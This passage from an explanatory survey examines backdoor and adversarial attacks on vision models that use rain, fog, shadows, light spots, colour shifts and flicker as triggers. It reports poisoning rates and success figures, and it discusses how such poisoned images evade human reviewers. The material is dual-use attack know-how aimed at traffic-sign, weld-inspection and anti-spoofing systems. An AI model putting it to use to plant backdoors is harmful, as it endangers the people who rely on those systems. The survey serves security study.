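In further tests on a dataset of denser crowds, rain and snow worked better than an overlay of light. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the many scattered points in rain and snow, which interfere with heads all over the picture. Snow also worked better the more of the picture it covered. These findings may not apply to classifiers, where a patch of a few pixels can be enough. A counting model produces a value for every part of the scene, and a small patch changes only the values near it.

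Pruning, which deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, removed the backdoor only by ruining the model's accuracy. By the time the predicted count on rainy images was back to 0.95 of the true count, the model overestimated ordinary crowds by 83%, and its average error had grown from 92 people to 416.

The main limitation is that the attack used a single rain picture. The models may have learned that particular arrangement of streaks, as Chen and colleagues' networks learned a particular cartoon. Testing with other rain pictures would show whether the trigger was rain in general.

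### Rain as a condition for another trigger

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, used a white square in the bottom left corner as the trigger on German traffic signs, and intended the backdoor to activate only if the image also showed rain. They added the rain with imgaug, a public image-editing library.

They poisoned 12% of the whole training set. Half of the poisoned images showed rainy signs with the square and were relabelled as the target class. The other half, called cover samples, showed the square without rain and kept their correct labels, to train the network to ignore the square in dry weather. The poisoned network gave the target class for 98.9% of rainy signs with the square. Rain alone set off the backdoor 2.5% of the time, and the square alone 1.1%. Clean accuracy was 97.5%, against 98.2% without the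 attack.

With 1% of the set poisoned, the success rate was still 72.4%, but the square also triggered the backdoor on 21.5% of dry signs. The network had learned to respond to the square before it learned to require rain. With 4% poisoned, the attack succeeded about 92% of the time, with false activations below 5%. Rain therefore seems harder to learn than a white square, at least when both are available.

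Ma and colleagues also tried a smaller network, with six layers instead of 18, in a version of the attack where the attacker controls training. The success rate fell from 99.2% to 92.8%, and the square set off the backdoor on 4.2% of dry signs, up from 0.6%. They suggest that the smaller network is less able to recognise the rain, so it relies more on the square.

These results are good evidence that a classifier can learn computed rain as a signal across 43 kinds of sign, but they don't show how well rain would work as the only trigger. Rain should be easier to learn if every poisoned image trained the network to respond to it alone, but without the square, the attacker would lose protection against accidental activation.

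Ma and colleagues also trained an object detector, a model that draws boxes around the things in a picture, to miss anyone wearing a certain blue T-shirt in the rain. They controlled the training and added 1,104 images to about 14,000. Half of the added images were rainy and had the wearer's box deleted. The detector then missed the wearer in 87 of 100 rainy test images. It also missed the person in 5 of 100 images with the shirt but no rain, and in 4 of 100 with rain and a different shirt.

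### Weather attacks on other kinds of model

Semantic segmentation models assign a class to every pixel, such as road, car or pedestrian. Wang, Shen and colleagues used simulated weather as the trigger for a backdoor in such models (*WBA*, 2026). They report that the attack had a high success rate after poisoning a small part of the training data, and that it kept working under various weather conditions and with different victim and target classes.

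An attacker could also poison the software that removes rain from images before they reach a classifier. Ding, Tian and colleagues describe a rain-removal model that usually works normally but, under a certain condition, changes the speed limit on a sign while removing the raindrops. Even a classifier with no backdoor would then report the wrong limit, because the altered image shows it. An owner who adds rain removal as a defence against rain triggers therefore needs to check the rain-removal model as well.

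### The fog equation

Fog is made of tiny droplets between the camera and the scene. They scatter some of the scene's light away from the camera and scatter daylight towards it, so distant objects fade into grey. The usual formula, called the atmospheric scattering model, is

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}.$$

$J$ is the brightness of a pixel in clear air, and $I$ is its brightness in fog. $A$ is the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission $t$ is the fraction of the scene's light that gets through. It depends on the fog's density $\beta$ and the distance $d$ to the object.

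Take a dark pixel with $J = 0.2$ in fog of brightness $A = 0.9$, at a distance where $\beta d = 1$. Then $t = e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, and

$$I = 0.2 \times 0.37 + 0.9 \times 0.63 \approx 0.64.$$

A bright pixel of 0.8 at the same distance becomes about 0.86. The difference between the two pixels falls from 0.6 in clear air to 0.22 in fog. The formula multiplies the difference between any two pixels at the same distance by $t$, which is why fog looks like a loss of contrast.

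### Why fog needs a depth estimate

Transmission falls quickly with distance. If $\beta$ is 0.02 per metre, a sign 10 metres away keeps 82% of its contrast and a tree 100 metres away keeps 14%. An ordinary photograph doesn't record distances, so the program also needs a depth map, which gives the distance to the object at each pixel. The attacker has to measure these distances with a depth sensor or estimate them with another model.

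A simpler method is to lay the same haze over every pixel. *Fooling the Image Dehazing Models by First Order Gradient* (2023) notes that real haze is not always uniform, because its density in the image depends on distance. With a uniform layer of $t = 0.5$, the sign and the tree in the example both keep half their contrast. This leaves the sign too faint and the tree too clear, which could not happen in real fog of even density. A backdoor trained on uniform haze might respond to that combination but not to real fog.

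*FriendNet* (2024) uses another shortcut to build a foggy version of PASCAL VOC, the photograph collection that also supplied the reflections for Refool. It treats the centre of each picture as the farthest point and makes the fog thickest there. This is reasonable for a view down a road, but in a photograph of a nearby traffic sign, the centre is usually the sign, so the fog would be thickest on one of the closest objects.

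For tightly cropped traffic signs, though, flat haze is nearly correct, because every part of the sign is about equally far from the camera and $t$ hardly varies across the crop. The fog equation then reduces to Chen and colleagues' blend with a plain grey picture, at a strength of $\alpha = 1 - t$. This trigger lowers contrast and shifts the image towards grey, but adds no shape or texture. A dirty lens or poor exposure can have much the same effect, so a backdoor trained on it might often fire by accident. Randomly varying image contrast during training might also weaken the trigger.

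The choice of $A$ also matters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a study of drone detection, used ten fog densities but kept $A$ at 0.5. At $\beta d = 1$, this setting darkens a sky pixel from 0.9 to 0.65, whereas $A = 0.9$ would leave it unchanged. A network could learn this darkening as part of the trigger.

Even with good depth maps, the standard formula leaves things out. *SynFog* (2024) notes that the formula ignores light that bounces off the scene into the fog, and that it works poorly at night. The paper instead simulates the paths of light through the fog, along with the camera's sensor and image processing. An attacker who wanted a trigger that real fog would set off might need a similar simulation, which takes much more computation than the one-line formula.

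### Fog attacks without a backdoor

No published backdoor in an image classifier appears to use fog as its trigger. The fog attacks on classifiers are adversarial. *AdvHaze* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses the scattering model to add haze that makes an ordinary classifier give a wrong answer. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) attacks classifiers of satellite and aerial images. It starts from patchy random noise that looks like fog, adjusts the patches step by step to increase the classifier's error, and smooths them after each step so they still look natural.

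In the satellite attack, the harm comes partly from the arrangement of the patches, which the attacker computes to exploit the model's weaknesses. Natural fog won't form that arrangement. A backdoor wouldn't need it, since training would teach the network to respond to ordinary fog. With false labels, such a backdoor would probably work on computer-generated fog, because blended pictures and rain overlays have already worked. It is harder to predict whether a clean-label version would work.

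### A shadow as a darkened triangle

A cast shadow removes light from one part of an object and leaves its colours roughly as they were. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, based their model on this. They convert the picture to LAB, a colour system that stores lightness in one channel, L, and colour in the other two, A and B. Inside a chosen polygon $P$, the program multiplies lightness by a number $k$:

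$$L' = \begin{cases} k\,L & \text{inside } P \text{ and on the sign} \\ L & \text{elsewhere.} \end{cases}$$

It leaves A and B unchanged and then converts the picture back to ordinary colours.

To choose $k$, the researchers measured the shadows in 400 photographs from a public shadow dataset. On average, the lightness in shadow was 0.43 times the lightness outside it. The ratios for the two colour channels were 0.99 and 0.90, so real shadows also change the colour slightly, which the model does not include. The model also gives every shadow a hard edge, although real shadows often have soft edges.

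On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, a patch of sign with $L = 70$ drops to $0.43 \times 70 \approx 30$. The patch then reflects only about 15% as much light as before, rather than 43%, because lightness follows human perception, which compresses differences in physical light.

The polygon could have any shape, but Zhong and colleagues used triangles because they look natural and are easy to cast. For each sign, a search program that needed only the classifier's outputs tried triangles in different positions and kept those that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the right answer. With $k = 0.43$, the attack succeeded on 98.23% of images in LISA, a set of US road signs, and 90.47% of the German signs. With fainter shadows, at $k = 0.70$, the rates fell to 72.71% and 66.73%.

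In a further test, the computed shadows were cast on real signs and filmed with a camera moving towards the sign. The classifier was wrong more than 95% of the time.

A car's camera takes many pictures of a sign as the car approaches, so one wrong answer may not matter. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, therefore looked for shadows that work over a whole sequence. The shadow keeps its shape and darkness, and only its size changes as the sign gets closer. They counted an attack as a success if the classifier got at least a set number of frames wrong. On the German signs, the attack succeeded in 52.3% to 87.5% of sequences, depending on that number and the type of shadow. The search favoured shadows that also shifted the regions a second network attends to, which raised the success rate by 11 to 18% over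 a search based only on the classifier's errors.

### What the shadow attacks imply for backdoors

Both shadow studies fooled unpoisoned models at test time, and there appears to be no published backdoor that uses a cast shadow as its trigger. The studies do show that a few lines of code can compute a plausible shadow, that an attacker can cast it on a real sign, and that a camera records it clearly enough to change a classifier's prediction.

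Zhong and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success. They say that a shadow can hardly force a particular wrong answer, because a triangle offers few ways to alter the image. Poisoning might remove this limit, since the attacker would choose the answer through the training data. But the position of each adversarial shadow is computed for its own sign, and successful searches took on average about 91 queries to the classifier for US signs and 127 for German ones. A backdoor needs a feature that all the poisoned shadows share and ordinary shadows lack, perhaps a certain shape or angle.

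Without such a feature, the attacker's poisoned images would compete with ordinary training data. Zhong and colleagues had to remove signs that were already dark or in shadow from their test images, and the training images probably include many more such signs. Those images would train the network to ignore shadows, just as rain overlays labelled with true counts trained the counting models to ignore rain.

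A shadow backdoor is also hard to measure because shadows can fool a network that was never poisoned. On German traffic signs, an attacker who searches for the best shadow for each sign gets a wrong answer from such a network about 90% of the time. A fair test of a backdoor would therefore use shadows fixed in advance.

### Rain, fog and shadow compared

| Effect | Part of the picture affected | Depends on distance? | Producing it in front of a camera | Published backdoors |
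|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops on the lens | Scattered patches | No | Easy with access to the camera | In classifiers |
| Rain streaks | Whole picture | Somewhat | Hard; the attacker must wait for rain | In counting models; in classifiers as a condition for a white square |
| Fog | Whole picture | Strongly | Hard; the attacker must wait for fog or make it | Apparently none in classifiers |
| Cast shadow | One region of an object | No | Easy in direct light | Apparently none |

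Many training programs crop their images at random. This can cut out a shadow or a raindrop, but fog and rain streaks remain because they cover the whole picture. An attacker can, however, give a local effect a recognisable shape, which fog on a cropped sign lacks.

Distance from the camera matters mostly when the attacker prepares the training images. A program can add shadows and lens drops to any labelled photograph without a depth map, but realistic fog requires a depth map for every picture. Rain streaks fall in between, because nearby drops leave large, separate streaks while distant rain merges into a haze, and a single overlay does not reproduce this difference.

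On a real road, a cast shadow is the most practical of these triggers. An attacker can cast it with a piece of card and remove it without touching the sign or the car, but it needs direct light and affects every car that passes while it is there. Drops on a lens affect only one car, but the attacker has to reach its camera. Rain and fog affect every car in the area.

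## Can a change of lighting or colour be a trigger?

An attacker can add light to one spot, or change the brightness or colour of the whole picture, instead of casting a shadow. Researchers have built working backdoors both ways, mostly with synthetic composites. Cropping can remove a spot of light or a shadow, but not a change to the whole picture. However, cameras and training programs routinely make similar changes to whole pictures.

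### A spot of light on a weld

In *An illumination based backdoor attack against crack detection systems*, Huo, Schmies and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that detects cracks during laser welding. They filmed thin steel sheets during welding and pulled on them, in some runs hard enough to crack the weld. A small neural network labelled each frame "crack" or "no crack", and without an attack it was right 99.26% of the time. The target class was "no crack", so that a faulty weld would pass.

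The trigger is a computed spot of light that fades towards its edge. At a distance $D$ from the centre, its brightness is

$$T = I\,(1 - D/R),$$

where $I$ is the brightness at the centre and $R$ is the radius. The program adds $T$ to each pixel inside the spot and caps the result at 255, which is white. With $I = 180$ and $R = 20$, a pixel 10 away from the centre gains $180 \times (1 - 10/20) = 90$. A pixel of 100 becomes 190, and a pixel of 200 becomes 255 because 290 is over the cap. At the very centre the spot adds 180, so any pixel that was already at 75 or more turns white.

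A real lamp brightens pale surfaces more than dark ones and can produce glare on bare metal. The formula leaves out these effects, and Huo and colleagues only added computed light to real welding frames, so we don't know whether a lamp in the workshop would trigger the backdoor.

The dirty-label attack added the spot to the crack frames of one weld, which made up 2% of all training frames, and relabelled them "no crack". The network then missed the crack in 94.29% of crack frames lit by the spot, while its accuracy on clean frames was 98.91%.

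### Why correct labels made the attack harder

Huo and colleagues also tried a clean-label attack, adding the spot only to frames correctly labelled as having no crack. At first it worked poorly. They attributed this to a problem Barni and colleagues described in 2019, that the network could recognise these frames without the trigger. They then also raised the contrast of the poisoned frames. This made the ordinary features harder to learn, so the network relied more on the light, and the attack's success rate reached 94.86%.

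The clean-label attack needed far more poisoned frames. Huo and colleagues give its poisoning rate as 40% in one table and 50% in another, apparently for the same experiment. Both figures could be correct if 40% is a share of all frames and 50% is a share of the no-crack frames. The training data came from two sound welds of nearly 4,000 frames each and ten cracked welds with about 200 crack frames each. If the researchers used only the crack frames from the cracked welds, they had about 10,000 frames in total. Poisoning one whole sound weld would then alter about 4,000 frames, which is 40% of all frames and 50% of the no-crack frames. The dirty-label attack altered about 200 frames, a twentieth as many.

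The clean-label attack succeeded 62.86% of the time when 10% of the no-crack frames were poisoned, and 100% of the time when 70% were. At 70%, however, clean accuracy fell to 92.23%, which an owner would probably notice.

### Smaller, dimmer and off-centre spots

The table shows how the success rate (%) depended on the spot. The standard spot had a radius of 20 pixels and a brightness of 180 in the clean-label attack, and a radius of 19 pixels and a brightness of 170 in the dirty-label attack. The frames were 128 by 64 pixels.

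| Spot of light | Clean-label | Dirty-label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, in the centre | 94.86 | 94.29 |
| Radius 1 pixel smaller | 62.39 | 81.71 |
| Radius 2 pixels smaller | 52.57 | 80.57 |
| Brightness 10 lower | 69.14 | 79.43 |
| Brightness 10 higher | 91.43 | 90.29 |
| Towards a corner (four positions) | 49.71 to 86.29 | 45.71 to 66.86 |

The researchers seem to have trained a new network for each setting, because clean accuracy, measured on frames without the spot, differs from row to row. Each row would then describe a separate backdoor, so these figures probably don't show what happens when someone moves or shrinks the light after training. Chance differences between training runs may also explain part of the pattern, since it is hard to see why one pixel of radius should make a 32-point difference or why a brighter spot should do slightly worse.

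The spot might also hide the crack. Strong light can make a network with no backdoor fail at test time, and with only two classes, every missed crack counts as a success for the attacker. Huo and colleagues don't report testing an unpoisoned network on lit frames, but their results at different poisoning rates suggest that the backdoor mattered. In the dirty-label attack, the success rate was 58.29% when they poisoned 5% of the crack frames and 98.86% when they poisoned 10%. If the spot was the same in both cases, hiding the crack can't explain the difference.

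The test was also small. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 175 crack frames, which is less than a quarter of a second of welding at the camera's 778 frames per second. The attack delayed the alarm but did not prevent it. In the example that Huo and colleagues plot, the light delayed the first reported crack from frame 1532 to frame 1654 in one backdoored network, and from frame 1521 to frame 1653 in the other. A system that stops at the first reported crack would still have stopped, about a sixth of a second later, after the laser had travelled less than 3 millimetres further.

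### One colour shift for every pixel

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Color Backdoor*, used a trigger with no shape or position. A program stores the colour of a pixel as three numbers, $p = (p_1, p_2, p_3)$, and the attack adds the same three numbers to every pixel:

$$p' = p + t, \qquad t = (t_1, t_2, t_3).$$

Suppose the three numbers are the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 1, and the shift is $(0.06, 0.02, 0.10)$. A mid-grey pixel of $(0.50, 0.50, 0.50)$ becomes $(0.56, 0.52, 0.60)$, which is slightly purple. A dark grey pixel changes by the same amounts, so the difference between the two pixels stays the same. Edges and shapes therefore remain, whereas fog would weaken them. Jiang and colleagues chose this trigger because people recognise objects more by shape than by colour.

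A large shift is easy for a network to learn but looks wrong to a person. To find a compromise, the researchers used particle swarm optimisation, a search method in which many candidates move around and share what they find. It starts with 200 random shifts. For each one, the attacker briefly trains a stand-in network on poisoned data and measures its error on the poisoned images. A low error means that the shift is easy to learn. Every candidate $t$ then moves by a step $v$:

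$$v \leftarrow \omega v + c_1 r_1 (b - t) + c_2 r_2 (g - t), \qquad t \leftarrow t + v.$$

Here $b$ is the best shift this candidate has tried so far, and $g$ is the best any candidate has tried. The constants $\omega$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the size of the step, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers. The search runs for 20 rounds.

Candidates are penalised if they change the pictures too much by any of three similarity measures. One of these, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, must be at least 20 decibels, which allows a typical error of about 10% of the full brightness range. (The paper's appendix lists this limit and the next one in the wrong order.) A change of that size would be visible next to the original, but someone checking the training data normally sees only the altered picture. The other two limits may also be stricter.

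Jiang and colleagues shifted the colours of 5% of the whole training set and relabelled those images as the target class. The attack succeeded 96% to 100% of the time on four datasets, including German traffic signs and ImageNet, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points. Randomly chosen shifts succeeded 84% to 92% of the time, 6 to 13 points less than those found by the swarm search. A grid search worked slightly better than the swarm search on three of the four datasets, but took about three times as long.

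A change in brightness alone can also be the trigger. *Appendix for Color Backdoor* (2023) describes an attack that added a small constant to every pixel of greyscale images. It succeeded more than 99% of the time on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. Both datasets show objects on a black background, which the added constant turns grey, so the signal was unusually easy to learn. The appendix also describes a physical test that used the light of an iPhone 13 as the trigger. It reports a success rate above 98% but not the number of photographs.

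### Why a uniform shift survives cropping and resizing

Cropping discards some pixels, but the rest keep the shift. Resizing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby ones. If the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, then

$$\sum_i w_i (p_i + t) = \sum_i w_i p_i + t,$$

so the resized picture has exactly the same shift. The same reasoning covers blurring. A spot of light, by contrast, shrinks with the picture.

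The blended triggers of Chen and colleagues cover the whole picture but can still fail when it is shrunk, because their pattern moves. Jiang and colleagues shrank triggered CIFAR-10 images by two pixels and filled the gap with black. The success rate of a blended trigger fell from 96% to 17%, while that of the colour shift fell only from 98% to 94%. On German traffic signs, the blended trigger still worked 88% of the time after shrinking, so the size of the colour shift's advantage depends on the data.

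Reflections also survived the shrinking on CIFAR-10, but after JPEG compression, the usual way of making photograph files smaller, the reflection attack succeeded only 45% of the time, compared with 97% for the colour shift. JPEG mostly discards fine detail and keeps the average colour of each small block, which a uniform shift changes.

### What colour augmentation does to the trigger

Many training programs randomly vary the brightness or colour of images, a practice called augmentation, so that the network learns to ignore such differences. This could weaken a colour trigger, because correctly labelled images from every class would sometimes have the same colour change as the trigger.

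Suppose the trigger raises brightness by $t$, and augmentation changes every training image by a random amount between $-a$ and $a$. Ordinary images then have shifts from $-a$ to $a$, and poisoned ones from $t-a$ to $t+a$. If $t$ is less than $2a$, the share of poisoned images whose shift also occurs among ordinary images is

$$\frac{2a - t}{2a}.$$

For $t = 0.1$ and $a = 0.2$, the two ranges overlap by 75%. For $a = 0.03$ they don't overlap, so augmentation should do little harm to the backdoor. Natural differences in lighting between photographs also increase the overlap.

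Jiang and colleagues tested this by randomly varying hue and saturation by up to 30% during training. The table shows the success rate (%) for shifts in six colour systems. The figures without augmentation come from the *Appendix for Color Backdoor*. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Colour system | CIFAR-10, no augmentation | CIFAR-10, augmentation | CIFAR-100, no augmentation | CIFAR-100, augmentation |
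|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 90.32 | 86.01 | 92.83 | 84.75 |
| HSV | 94.26 | 81.62 | 93.15 | 80.43 |
| LAB | 97.44 | 93.10 | 96.74 | 85.26 |
| YCbCr | 93.50 | 87.89 | 82.95 | 85.94 |
| XYZ | 99.16 | 96.80 | 97.84 | 90.17 |
| LUV | 97.55 | 91.09 | 96.27 | 88.32 |

Augmentation lowered the success rate in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but never below 80%. The drop was largest for HSV on both datasets, at about 13 points. HSV stores hue and saturation as separate numbers, so a shift in HSV most resembles the augmentation. The researchers don't mention varying brightness. The backdoors may have relied on that part of the shift, so varying it too might weaken them more.

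Augmentation is a bigger obstacle when a network learns without labels, by matching differently altered copies of the same picture. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) notes that most of these training methods change colours at random and turn some pictures grey, and that these changes overlap with the trigger. Its attack therefore searches for a trigger with colours outside the augmentation's usual range.

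A user of the finished model could also vary colours at test time. When Jiang and colleagues randomly shifted the colours of each test image, the attack's success rate fell sharply if the shift opposed the trigger and cancelled it, but otherwise stayed high or even rose. The backdoor therefore responds to a range of similar shifts. That would help an attacker who can't reproduce the colour exactly, but evening light or a badly set camera might also activate the backdoor by accident. *Rethinking the Design of Backdoor Triggers and Adversarial Perturbations*, a later paper by Jiang, Li and colleagues, also considers turning each picture grey and having a program recolour it, which should remove a shift in hue but might leave one in brightness.

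### A sunset style

Real evening light changes some pixels more than others. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) used a neural network to make ordinary pictures look as if they were taken at sunset, a method known as DFST.

The redrawing network is a CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two sets of pictures without needing the same scene in both. One part turns ordinary pictures into sunset pictures, and another part turns them back. Two further networks are trained to tell the results from real pictures in each set. Training also penalises any difference between a picture and its copy after it has been translated there and back, so the translation has to preserve the content. Cheng and colleagues trained the CycleGAN with 250 pictures from the sunrise category of a public weather collection.

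They then relabelled sunset versions of training images as the target class, using 2% of the training set for CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded at least 97.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, German signs and a ten-class part of ImageNet, and 85% to 92% of the time on faces. As a control, they showed sunset pictures to unpoisoned networks, which classified 55% to 88% of them correctly. The style alone therefore causes many errors, but far too few to explain success rates near 98%. The same networks classified only 41% to 67% of pictures with computed reflections correctly, so this control is at least as necessary for reflection attacks.

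Cheng and colleagues found that a plain filter that tinted pictures purple also set off the poisoned network's backdoor. The sunset pictures were all slightly purple, and the network had learned the tint because it was enough to tell them apart from the rest. An attacker who can only poison data may therefore get much the same backdoor from adding realistic evening light as from adding a constant to every pixel.

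To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues assumed an attacker who also controls the training. They looked for neurons that reacted much more strongly to sunset pictures than to the originals, and trained a small network to make images that activated those neurons. They added these images to the training data with correct labels and retrained the model, so that the tint alone no longer led to the target class. They repeated this until they could find no further simple features. Ma and colleagues used the same idea to train a network to ignore a white square in dry weather.

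The backdoors still worked at least 97% of the time when the researchers changed the brightness, saturation or contrast of images of German signs by 20% at test time. This does not show whether the backdoor would form if the training images also varied. They also did not test photographs of signs taken at a real sunset. Because the network learned to ignore simple tints, it may respond only to the particular way the CycleGAN renders evening light.

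### Brightness that rises and falls in a video

In a video, the trigger can be the way brightness changes over time. Bhalerao, Kallas and colleagues (2019), in *Luminance-based video backdoor attack against anti-spoofing rebroadcast detection*, attacked a network that protects face recognition by checking whether the camera sees a live person or a video on a screen. The attacker wants it to accept the screen. If $x_j$ is frame number $j$ and $F$ is the number of frames per second, the program replaces the frame with

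$$x'_j = x_j\left[(1-\Delta) + \Delta \sin(2\pi\omega j/F)\right].$$

The video brightens and dims $\omega$ times a second. With $\Delta = 0.05$, its brightness moves between 90% and 100% of the original. A dark room dims every frame by the same factor, so it produces no flicker for the network to detect. Brightness augmentation that applies the same change to every frame of a clip should therefore leave this trigger intact.

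With false labels, poisoning 3% of the screen recordings was enough for a successful attack, especially if the attacker made the flicker stronger at test time. A strong flicker also fooled an unpoisoned network some of the time, so part of the success at high strengths did not come from the backdoor. With correct labels, the attack succeeded only a little more than half the time, even after the researchers poisoned half of the live clips.

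Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022) made a clean-label version work in *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*. They changed only the blue channel of each frame, because human eyes are least sensitive to blue. In the poisoned clips, the blue channel alternated between 100% and 86% of its original value from one frame to the next. They chose to poison the clips that a stand-in network was worst at recognising as live. Like the altered contrast in the welding attack, this made the attacked network more likely to rely on the trigger.

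They poisoned 40% of the live clips, or about 10% of the whole set, and used a stronger flicker at test time. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with the hardest clips and 7% with clips chosen at random. Clean accuracy fell from about 99% to 96%. On a different type of video network, randomly chosen clips also worked, with 91% success at the strongest flicker, so the choice of clips matters more for some networks than for others. To find the hardest clips, the attacker has to see most of the training data, not just the part they poison.

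The trigger in a replayed video must also still work after the video is shown on a screen and filmed again, which Bhalerao and colleagues only simulated. Rotating, zooming and skewing the frames did not change the success rate, changing the contrast curve lowered it slightly, and correcting the white balance raised it slightly. They suggested that an attacker could produce the flicker by changing the light in the room, but did not try it. Other proposed ways to put such signals in front of a camera include coloured filters, flickering LEDs, lasers and fluorescent ink.

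## Why do people and filters checking the training data miss these images?

Reflections, shadows and changes of light could get past both human reviewers and filters that search for images that don't belong, for four reasons: the label may be correct, ordinary photographs contain the same effects, each poisoned image can look different, and people are poor judges of light. Liu and colleagues rely on the first three when they call their reflections stealthy, but they did not run a filter on the poisoned images or ask people to inspect them. They offer only similarity scores and a few attention maps. When a rival team later asked people to look for the reflections, the participants found nearly all of them.

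### Correct labels protect only some of the attacks

The reflection attack, the clean-label attack on welds and the blue flicker in videos all left the labels correct. The colour shifts, the sunset pictures and the combination of rain with a white square relied on false labels, which a reviewer can catch without noticing the trigger.

Suppose an attacker relabels 5% of the training set, as Jiang and colleagues did with their colour shift. A reviewer who checks 100 random images then has a $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or more than 99%, chance of seeing at least one false label. At 2%, the rate Cheng and colleagues used for sunset pictures on CIFAR-10, the chance is still 87%. One false label is weak evidence of an attack, since untampered datasets contain some too, but several false labels for the same class would be hard to explain. Relabelling also changes class sizes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images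 per class, so moving 5% of all 50,000 into one class could make that class 50% larger.

With correct labels, this kind of check finds nothing, so the attack depends on whether the effect looks innocent.

### What the similarity scores measure

To show that their reflections are hard to see, Liu and colleagues compared 500 poisoned images of Chinese traffic signs with the originals. Their main measure was the mean square error, the average squared change in brightness over all $n$ pixel values:

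$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x'_i - x_i)^2.$$

It was 75 for reflections, 202 for the stripes used by Barni and colleagues, and 274 for the attack that combines noise with a patch.

They also scored each kind of reflection on the German signs. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small regions, and equals 1 for identical pictures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, where a higher figure means a closer match.

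| Reflection | SSIM | PSNR (decibels) | Mean square error | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.883 | 26.68 | 62.11 | 87.30 |
| Blurred | 0.896 | 27.45 | 60.54 | 90.46 |
| Double | 0.786 | 23.01 | 95.87 | 90.33 |
| Mixed | 0.828 | 24.98 | 73.44 | 91.67 |

Blurred reflections changed the pictures least and double reflections changed them most, but the blurred ones worked just as well. An attacker who cared mainly about stealth would therefore lose little by using only blurred reflections.

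However, the figures for reflections don't agree with each other. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, PSNR is $10\log_{10}(255^2/\text{MSE})$, so a mean square error of 73.44 corresponds to about 29.5 decibels, not 24.98. Averaging over many images can't explain the gap, because it would push the average above 29.5. A PSNR of 24.98 decibels implies a mean square error of at least 207, which is no better than the stripes. The figure for the stripes is easy to confirm, since a wave of height 20 has a mean square of $20^2/2 = 200$.

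The published settings for reflections also suggest a larger change. A sharp reflection of average strength, $\alpha = 0.225$, adds about 29 brightness levels wherever the reflected picture is mid-grey. The square of that change is about 830, more than ten times the published figure for sharp reflections. Perhaps the program darkened the reflected pictures first, or used another brightness scale for PSNR. Either way, the claim that reflections distort images much less than the rival triggers is uncertain.

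### A small change can still look wrong

Even a correct similarity score is a poor guide to whether a reviewer will notice the trigger, because the score compares the image with the original, which the reviewer never sees. A passing cloud that darkens every pixel by 20 levels gives a mean square error of 400, but nobody would find the photograph suspicious. A 3-by-3 checkerboard in the corner of a 32-by-32 image is plainly artificial, but if it changes each pixel it covers by 100 levels, the error is only 88, because it covers just 9 of the image's 1,024 pixels.

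A reflection has to make sense in the scene. For one to appear across a road sign, there must be glass between the camera and the sign, such as a windscreen. A pedestrian photographing the sign would usually have none. The reflected objects also have to be on the camera's side of the glass. The Refool program paired reflections and photographs at random, so it could lay a reflection of a living room over a motorway sign. Shop displays and museum exhibits would be more convincing subjects, because people often photograph them through glass.

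Other effects are easier to explain. A slight colour shift could come from a badly set camera, and almost any object outdoors can have a shadow on it. Rain is plausible on a grey day but odd on a sign in bright sunshine. Similarity scores don't measure how plausible an effect is in its scene.

### Attention maps

Liu and colleagues also computed attention maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer. In the maps they show, for one face and one traffic sign, the network's attention stayed close to the face or sign with reflections, while the two other triggers pulled it away or spread it out in stripes.

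Two pictures are too few to establish a general difference. The maps also don't show whether the network is using the sign or the reflection over it, since both occupy the same pixels. Someone can only make such a map after training a network, so the maps are weak evidence of whether a reviewer would have noticed the pictures beforehand. At most, they suggest that an owner who checked a poisoned model's maps might see nothing unusual.

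### Forty people looked for the reflections

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) tested five triggers on human judges. For each trigger, they mixed 25 pictures of German traffic signs with an altered copy of each. Forty people judged whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers per trigger. The judges first learned how the attack worked and what its pictures looked like.

| Trigger | Altered pictures judged genuine (%) | Genuine pictures judged altered (%) |
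|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Blended image | 1.4 | 10.1 |
| Stripes | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Reflection | 2.3 | 13.1 |
| Slight warping | 38.6 | 17.4 |

The judges caught 97.7% of the reflections. They missed reflections less often than they missed patches, and about as rarely as they missed the stripes, which Liu and colleagues had called suspicious. This is strong evidence that people can see the reflections.

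The test made detection easier than it would be in practice, though. Unlike a reviewer checking labels, the judges knew what to look for, had a set in which half the pictures were altered, and saw the original of every altered sign somewhere in that set. Nguyen and Tran also had an interest in the result, because the warping was their own trigger. They don't report how strong they made the reflections or how large the pictures were on screen. Stronger reflections than in the 2020 attack would have made the judges' task easier still.

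The errors on genuine pictures offer some support for the claim that reflection triggers blend in with clean data. The genuine signs were apparently the same 25 in every test, but people called them altered 13.1% of the time when looking for reflections and 2.6% when looking for stripes. Ordinary photographs contain pale smears and odd highlights that could pass for a faint reflection, but few contain regular stripes.

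In the German dataset that Liu and colleagues attacked, reviewers with the error rates in the table would flag about 147 of the roughly 150 poisoned images and about 605 of the roughly 4,600 genuine ones. Because of these false alarms, only about a fifth of the flagged images would be poisoned. Deleting every flagged image would still remove nearly all the poison, and many owners could accept losing 13% of the clean data.

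### People rarely check whether the light makes sense

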